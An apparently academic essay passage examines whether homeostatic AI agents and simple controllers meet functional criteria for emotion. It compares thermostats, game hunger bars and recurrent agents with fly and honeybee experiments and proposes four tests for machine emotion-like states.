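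A homeostatic agent can pass without running out of fuel. Keramati and Gutkin's overeating agents earned a reward bonus for palatable food, whatever their needs, and nobody claimed that they felt anything. Suppose that drive is the square of the deficit, and that a drug with no nutritional value always earns a bonus of 4. A unit of ordinary food is worth 5 at a deficit of 3, and 3 at a deficit of 2. If the agent chooses by immediate reward and both places are within reach, it eats whenever its deficit is 3 or more and otherwise goes to the drug. It prefers the place that does it no good, but it survives because it leaves to eat when its deficit grows. Yet it reads its energy level exactly, so it has none of the uncertainty that is supposed to make the difference.

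Solms and colleagues would not regard this as a counterexample, because they think the mechanism matters, not the behaviour. But then the test is unlikely to change anyone's mind, since a pass won't persuade people who reject the claim that inference under uncertainty produces feeling, and those who already accept it don't need the agent to pass.

### Simulated and living bodies

Other theories of consciousness also combine a function with the material that carries it out. Paul and colleagues point out that whether another species counts as conscious can depend on which of the two matters. Descartes associated consciousness with the pineal gland and with flexible reasoning and language. Many animals have the gland, but he denied that they were conscious because he thought they lacked the reasoning. A homeostatic program may have the reverse combination, with the function but not the living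 tissue.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the tissue may well matter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He agrees with Solms on many points. He thinks emotional experience may depend on the brain's best guesses about the condition of the body, and that these guesses serve mainly to control it. The brain's expectations can serve as setpoints, which it fulfils by acting. On his account, this is why emotions feel good or bad while visual experiences present objects in space.

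Seth distinguishes simulating a process from producing it. A computer that simulates a rainstorm does not make anything wet. Similarly, a simulation of the processes behind consciousness is certain to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which he doubts. A defender of the agent might reply that simulated rain is wet for people inside the simulation, and that a falling energy store is likewise bad for the agent. Seth answers that this assumes the simulated people can experience something, which is the point in dispute.

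He also argues that self-maintenance in an organism extends down to its cells, which continually rebuild their own material and the boundary around it, a property called autopoiesis. Even the firing of neurons may partly serve to keep them healthy, by preventing a build-up of damaging chemicals. A computer doesn't produce itself, and its processor is in the same condition whether the simulated energy store is full or empty. Seth concludes that if his positive case is right, artificial consciousness will require machines that are "in some relevant sense alive", though he doesn't insist that such life be based on carbon.

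Solms and colleagues cite Seth in support of their view. They quote him as allowing that robots with physical bodies could have real, non-biological forms of homeostasis, though not autopoiesis, and they say he accepts that this would bring real artificial consciousness. Even on their reading, Seth is talking about physical robots, while their own agent has a simulated body. They also describe the principles behind Seth's theory, including active inference and autopoiesis, as functions that don't depend on any particular material. But Seth thinks that in organisms, predictive processing plausibly does depend on the material.

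In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine can have those properties without being alive, they can't be the reason consciousness requires life.

### What turns on the word

In reply to LeDoux, Anderson and Adolphs argue that feeling is one effect of an emotional state and not part of it. They add that giving up the word "emotion" would leave research on people and research on animals without a common subject and make the two harder to compare.

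This dispute is largely about vocabulary. If a homeostatic agent had a graded, lasting central state with many effects but felt nothing, Anderson and Adolphs could call the state an unfelt emotion, and LeDoux could call it something like a survival circuit. No experiment would favour either label, because both sides agree about what the agent does and feels. Still, people who hear that a robot is afraid will tend to assume that it suffers, which is a reason to prefer LeDoux's usage for machines. Anderson and Adolphs's usage makes it easier to ask what the robot's state has in common with a fly's.

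Whether feelings affect behaviour is a question of fact. In Anderson and Adolphs's scheme, a central state causes both the feeling and the behaviour, so an agent could in principle perform the whole function of an emotion and feel nothing. Solms and colleagues say that feelings have causal power, and that an animal short of air struggles to find it because it feels that it is suffocating. If they are right, nothing could perform the whole function without feeling.

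Solms and Seth also have a factual disagreement about whether a program regulating a simulated body could have experiences. Renaming the agent's states would not settle it. Neither would finding that the states meet all four criteria, because the criteria leave open whether the states are felt.

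## Whether simple controllers pass too, and which tests would tell

Even if emotion doesn't require feeling, the four criteria may be too easy for a machine to meet. A number in a program can vary by degree and keeps its value until something changes it, so scalability and a kind of persistence are easy to program. If a central-heating controller meets the criteria about as well as a homeostatic agent does, meeting them is weak evidence of emotion in either.

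Anderson and Adolphs came close to this objection when they answered the charge that flies are complicated little robots. They cite Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments about toy vehicles with sensors wired straight to their motors. One of these vehicles speeds away from a light as if afraid. Anderson and Adolphs reply that a robot without a central state has no emotions, which covers that vehicle but not a controller that acts on an internal variable.

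### From thermostats to moods

A thermostat might switch a heater on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. The heater is either on or off, so the thermostat's response can't vary in intensity. At 20 degrees the heater can be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling, which gives the thermostat a little persistence. An open window and a frosty night have the same effect on the thermostat, but its only response to either is to switch the heater on.

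Many controllers also keep a running total of past error. One might set its output like this, where the error is the setpoint minus the temperature and the weights are arbitrary:

extra heat = 2 × current error + 0.5 × accumulated error

Suppose the setpoint is 20 and an open window holds the room at 18 for five minutes. The accumulated error grows by 2 each minute and reaches 10. Someone then shuts the window and brings the room back to 20 with a portable stove. The current error is zero, but the controller still supplies 5 units of extra heat. It keeps overheating the room until negative errors cancel the total, which takes ten minutes if the room stays one degree too warm.

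A longer or colder spell leaves a larger accumulated error, and a hot spell leaves a negative one, so the error is graded and signed. It also remains after the window has been closed and the cold has passed, which makes it persistent in the strict sense, unlike the basic homeostatic agent's energy reading. This simple calculation, which engineers have used for about a century, meets three of the four criteria, though nobody would call it an emotion.

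Characters in many video games have a hunger bar. As it empties, a character might walk more slowly, fight badly and turn down work. These effects are more varied than those of the basic agent's energy reading, but the designer wrote each of them separately, and they stop when the character eats.

A program that earns a point for every coin it finds in a maze learns values that are graded and can be positive or negative. But it has no internal state that can change while its surroundings stay the same, so apart from random exploration, two copies with the same stored values will always do the same thing in the same corridor.

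| Machine | Scalability | Valence | Persistence once the variable is back to normal | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | No | Heat or no heat | Only between its two switching points | Many causes, one effect |
| Controller with accumulated error | Yes | Positive or negative | Yes | Many causes, one effect |
| Game character with a hunger bar | Yes | Negative only | No | As many effects as the designer writes |
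| Learner with a fixed external reward | Yes, in its learned values | Positive or negative | Only as stored values | No state to carry from one situation to another |
| Basic homeostatic agent | Yes | Through its actions | No | Many causes; affects every choice it has learned |
| Agent with mood or recurrent memory | Yes | Yes for mood; for memory, depends on training | Yes for mood; possible for memory | Can affect unrelated choices |

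Generalization separates these machines better than the other criteria, but parts of it are also easy to meet. In anything with a sensor, many causes can lead to one state. A designer can add effects one at a time, as in the game, and could connect the heating controller's total to the blinds and the fans. But the controllers lack the kind of carry-over seen in the shaken honeybees.

Their states also can't acquire new causes, as a rodent's fear does when a tone comes to predict a shock. Anderson and Adolphs locate much of this learning between the senses and the central state. Experience can't make a tone empty a hunger bar. Likewise, a cue for cold changes what the basic homeostatic agent does, because the cue has a learned value, but it doesn't change the agent's temperature reading. A mood variable, however, can acquire new causes. Once the agent has learned that a cue predicts harm,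 an unexpected appearance of the cue produces a negative prediction error, which lowers the agent's mood.

### Three replies

One reply is that emotion comes in degrees, and that the heating controller has a little of what makes up an emotion. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to animals in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*. They want the debate to focus on how a species' affective processes work rather than on whether it "has" emotions, and they attribute rudimentary arousal and valence even to some single-celled organisms.

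This fits Anderson and Adolphs's advice to look for "some or all" of the properties. But the machines in the table can't be ranked on a single scale. The heating controller does better than the basic agent on persistence and worse on generalization. The criteria include no rule for weighing one against the other, so anyone who wants an overall verdict has to decide which property matters most.

Another reply is to add criteria. Baciadonna and colleagues use seven "building blocks". They add global coordination (the state engages the whole organism), automaticity (it changes behaviour quickly and involuntarily) and social communication to the original four. Every controller meets the automaticity criterion. A game character's hunger bar can meet the other two by slowing the character's whole body and putting an icon above its head for other players to see. The longer list is therefore harder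 for the heating controller to meet, but not for the game character.

Requiring that a state be able to acquire new causes would exclude both of them and the basic agent's energy reading. But this is stricter than what Anderson and Adolphs require, since they accept that the link between a stimulus and an emotion can be inherited.

Someone could also hold that the criteria apply only to creatures with nervous systems. Anderson and Adolphs explain that "central" refers to the central nervous system, and they call emotions a type of neural state. Taken literally, this excludes every program. Yet their paper, like Adolphs and Andler's, leaves room for such states in machines. The literal reading would also rule out emotions in machines without examining any.

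A more convincing version of this reply is that the criteria help to detect something hidden in an animal. If a fly's response grows with repetition and outlasts the threat, something inside the fly has probably changed, and a simple reflex would not explain that. A controller's internal variable can be read directly from its program, so observing that it is graded and persistent reveals nothing new. On this view, the thermostat doesn't refute the criteria, but meeting them is only weak evidence that a homeostatic agent has emotions. An effect that the designer hadn't programmed would be more informative, and the experiments on flies and bees suggest how to look for one.

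### Shadows over flies

Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues, including Anderson, tested whether a fly's reaction to a passing shadow is only a reflex (*Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, 2015). They confined flies in an arena and repeatedly passed a shadow overhead. The flies ran faster, hopped more, and occasionally froze. The running and hopping increased with the number and frequency of the shadows and continued after the shadows stopped.

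The shadows also drove feeding flies away from their food. Gibson told Vice that the flies were starving but left. They were slow to return, and slower after more shadows. Gibson and colleagues take the departure as a sign of negative valence and of generalization to another context. They take the delay as a sign of an internal state that fades slowly.

They model this state as a leaky integrator, a total that rises with each shadow and drains away over time. In a simple version, each shadow adds 1 and the total loses a fifth of its value every second. Suppose a fly goes back to the food once the total falls below 0.5. After one shadow it waits 4 seconds. After ten shadows a second apart, the total is about 4.5 and the fly waits 10 seconds. If the shadows are ten seconds apart, the total never rises above about 1.1, because most of each shadow's contribution drains away before the next arrives.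 In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, too, responses built up only when the interval between shadows was short enough.

Apart from the leak, this total is the same as the heating controller's accumulated error. The flies' graded and persistent response is good evidence against a reflex, but a very simple device could produce it. The same total also seems to affect behaviours as different as hopping and feeding, which is stronger evidence for an emotion-like state.

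Whether a fly freezes or flees from a threat depends partly on what it was already doing. The 2022 review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* cites work by Zacarias and colleagues in which flies that were walking slowly when a threat loomed were more likely to freeze than to flee. This later finding complicates the account in Anderson and Adolphs's article for the Simons Foundation, which treats a switch from freezing to fleeing to fighting as a change in an emotion's intensity.

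de la Flor, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, put flies in an arena with a live spider or mantis caged in the middle. The flies kept away from the predator but explored more after seeing it, although defensive reactions often suppress exploration. Baciadonna and colleagues also describe flies that had received inescapable shocks. The effects showed in how persistently the flies moved about, but not in their courtship or in how they walked in an open field. A state with such limited effects generalizes less than we would expect of fear in a mammal.

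### Shaken bees

The honeybee experiment is a better model for testing carry-over, because the shaking had nothing to do with the odours. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) harnessed bees and trained them on two mixtures of the same two chemicals. They paired a 1:9 mixture with sugar water and a 9:1 mixture with bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar water. Over 12 trials, the bees learned to extend their mouthparts to the first mixture and, less reliably, to hold back from the second.

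The researchers then shook half the bees on a laboratory mixer for 60 seconds to imitate a predator breaking into the hive. Within five minutes, they began testing every bee on the two familiar mixtures and three intermediate ones, without food or quinine.

The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 controls to respond to the punished mixture and to the new mixture closest to it. They responded to the rewarded mixture about as often as the controls, so they hadn't simply lost interest in food. In a separate group of bees, the same shaking roughly halved dopamine in the insects' equivalent of blood and also lowered serotonin and octopamine.

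Shaking had its greatest effect on the bees' response to the punished mixture, which wasn't ambiguous. Bateson and colleagues could detect this effect because the task was hard and some bees still responded to that mixture after training. They say the shaken bees may have thought punishment more likely or may have been more affected by the prospect of it.

Baciadonna and colleagues suggest that arousal may instead have made the bees better at telling odours apart. Such bees would respond less to mixtures resembling the punished one but normally to the rewarded one. The bees did respond this way, so the result doesn't distinguish pessimism from better odour discrimination.

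According to Baciadonna and colleagues, Schlüns and colleagues used the same protocol and also found that shaken honeybees responded less to odours resembling the one paired with punishment. Solvi and colleagues looked for the opposite bias in bumblebees. Bees that had received an unexpected drop of concentrated sugar water approached ambiguous cues faster than other bees. Critics suggested that the sugar had only made them keener to forage.

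Strang and Muth then found that bees given sugar responded more to ambiguous cues but less to entirely new ones. They attribute this to "peak shift", which doesn't require a change of mood. In peak shift, an animal responds most strongly to a cue slightly further from the unrewarded cue than the rewarded cue is. When they trained bees in ways that reduced peak shift, the sugar made no difference.

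In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) tried to rule out changes in motivation and attention. They trained bumblebees to associate one colour with a high reward in one chamber and another colour with a low reward in a second chamber. When shown a colour in between, stressed bees were less likely than controls to enter the high-reward chamber. The bees had to choose one of the chambers, so a general reluctance to act can't explain the result. Deakin and colleagues also gave flies a choice and found a similar bias after shaking them, but they tested the flies in groups, where the flies could have influenced one another.

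### Setting up the tests for an agent

A programmer can copy a trained agent and disturb only one of the copies. If both receive the same random numbers, any difference in their behaviour comes from the disturbance. The learned values should stay frozen during the test. Otherwise the disturbed copy would learn to associate a sudden loss of energy with whatever it was doing at the time, and the copies might differ only because of that learning.

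The heating controller is a useful comparison because a result that it would also produce is weak evidence that the agent has a functional emotion. None of the four tests below provides evidence for or against the view that an emotion must be felt. Gibson likewise told Caltech's news service that such work on flies can't show whether they have feelings.

### Disturb a variable and restore it

The experimenter takes two copies of the agent, lowers the energy of one from 10 to 5, leaves it there for 20 steps, refills it and compares the two. The basic agent's equations predict that the copies will behave identically from the first step after the refill, because both have an energy of 10 and the same stored values. Someone who thinks the agent is merely driven would expect this result, because a need disappears when the agent meets it.

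A recurrent agent may behave differently for a while, because its hidden state still reflects the low readings. Whether it does depends on whether remembering them was useful during training, so its behavior can't be predicted from the equations alone. The experimenter would also have to rule out ordinary memory, for example by keeping both copies in an empty room for those 20 steps so that neither learns where food is.

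A simple mood variable should persist after the refill, but it should resemble relief more than distress. When learned values are frozen, it will show in behaviour only if it influences choices directly, rather than by changing those values.

Lingering caution would remove the main weakness in the case for a functional emotion and favour the view that emotion lies partly in mood. It would not be enough on its own, because the heating controller also passes this test. Dulberg and colleagues disturbed an internal variable by fixing one of an agent's four levels at 20, but they measured how steady the other three stayed, which tests regulation.

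### Repeat the disturbance

A test modeled on the fly experiment would vary the number of disturbances and the time between them. Suppose each shock takes 2 units of energy from an agent at its setpoint, which raises its drive from 0 to 4, and the programmer restores the energy one step later. The basic agent should behave the same after ten shocks as after none. If the programmer didn't restore the energy, the deficits would add up, but that would only make the agent hungrier.

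The table gives predictions for an ordinary mood variable, which averages all prediction errors, and for a stress variable, which averages only the bad ones. Both variables update at a rate of 0.1. The agent has learned no expectations, and the figures are for the moment just after the last restoration.

| Shocks | Stress (higher is worse) | Ordinary mood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| 5, every 2 steps | 1.23 | +0.14 |
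| 10, every 2 steps | 1.66 | +0.18 |
| 10, every 20 steps | 0.41 | +0.05 |

As in the flies, stress grows with the number of shocks when they are close together and hardly grows when they are far apart. Ordinary mood rises slightly with each shock, since each one ends in relief. Mendl and Paul expect repeated bad events to produce a negative mood-like state in animals. An agent whose mood rose with each shock would therefore count against treating a simple running average as an emotion, although this objection would not apply to the stress variable.

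A recurrent network might learn to keep either kind of total or neither. Keeping count could help the agent survive if shocks came in clusters during training, because one shock would predict more, but it would not help if they came independently. Accumulation would make a central state with a memory more plausible, but it would add little to the case for a functional emotion, because a leaky integrator can produce it with one line of code. The stress variable in Tiwari's pole-balancing agent rose after gravity changed and never came back down, so that experiment could not show whether separate disturbances add up.

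### Disturb in one place and test in another

In the account of human decisions that Mendl and Paul build on, a sunny day can put someone in a good mood and so affect a decision unrelated to the weather. This test looks for a similar influence in an agent. Suppose the agent learns that a low tone means 2 units of food behind the left door and a high tone means 1 unit behind the right door, with nothing behind the wrong door. The experimenter takes two copies of the trained agent, chills one in a different room, warms it up again, and then plays both copies tones pitched between the low and high ones.

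The table-based agent has no learned values for a tone it has never heard, so it will choose at random, whether or not it has been chilled. A version with a neural network will respond to intermediate tones in a graded way, but two copies with the same internal readings will still respond alike. Neither version should therefore show a bias.

The experimenter must restore all the internal variables before the test, because hunger can make an agent look optimistic even when the test has two choices. Suppose drive is the square of the energy deficit. At a deficit of 2, the larger meal reduces drive by 4 and the smaller one by 3, so the agent should choose the left door if it estimates the chance of food there at above 43 per cent. At a deficit of 5, the reductions are 16 and 9, and the threshold falls to 36 per cent.

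A mood variable will bias the agent's choice only if the programmer connects it in the right way. If it adds the same amount to the value of both doors, the choice stays the same. If it lowers the agent's estimate of the chance of a large reward, the chilled copy will choose the left door less often. In an agent that stores chances and rewards separately, the experimenter could also check which had changed, a question that Bateson and colleagues had to leave open for bees.

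A recurrent agent might show a bias if bad luck in one room had tended to coincide with bad luck in the other during training. The experimenter should also play the two original tones and some completely new ones. Sharper discrimination would make the chilled copy more accurate with tones near the originals, whereas pessimism would make it choose the right door more often.

Of the four tests, this one could give the strongest evidence that the agent has a functional emotion, because the heating controller cannot pass it and a hunger bar could pass only if its designer had scripted the effect. Passing would also count against the view that the agent is merely driven, since the agent would no longer have any need by then. The result would be more persuasive in a recurrent agent, where the bias would have come from training, than in one whose programmer had deliberately linked mood to the odds.

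### Change one variable and count the effects

Anderson and Adolphs's "acid test" for a central state is whether disturbing it changes several of its outputs in parallel. They cite the fly's body clock and a small cluster of fly neurons. When researchers activated or inhibited the cluster, several distinct aggressive behaviours rose or fell together.

The experimenter would change one of the agent's internal variables at a time and record which direction the agent takes, what risks it accepts, how much it explores and how fast it learns. Changing the basic agent's energy reading should alter its choices in every situation it has learned about, but not how much it explores or how fast it learns, because those are fixed settings.

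Counting effects also requires a rule for what counts as one effect. A hungry agent may turn towards food in a hundred places, but these turns are all the same kind of effect and serve the same need. Baciadonna and colleagues describe a more varied pattern in flies after prolonged vibration. The flies walked less of their own accord, courted less and responded less to sweetness, though they still moved towards light as usual. Antidepressants such as fluoxetine restored these behaviours.

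If an agent's mood is programmed, the count will mostly reflect the connections the programmer made. Tiwari's stress variable sets only the learning rate, so it has one direct effect. The result is harder to predict for a recurrent agent, because its hidden state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. The experimenter would have to search those numbers for a pattern that shifted several unrelated behaviours at once. Finding one would be evidence that the agent has a functional emotion, especially if nobody had designed the pattern.

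However, a hunger bar passes the acid test easily. Passing shows that an agent has a central state, but hunger is a central state too, so someone who thinks the agent has only drives can accept the result. Keramati and Gutkin, Laurencon, Dulberg, Yoshida and their colleagues built homeostatic agents but did not run this test in the experiments they describe, which measured regulation, survival and cooperation. Tiwari came closer by disconnecting stress from the learning rate, but recorded only how well the agent then performed its task.
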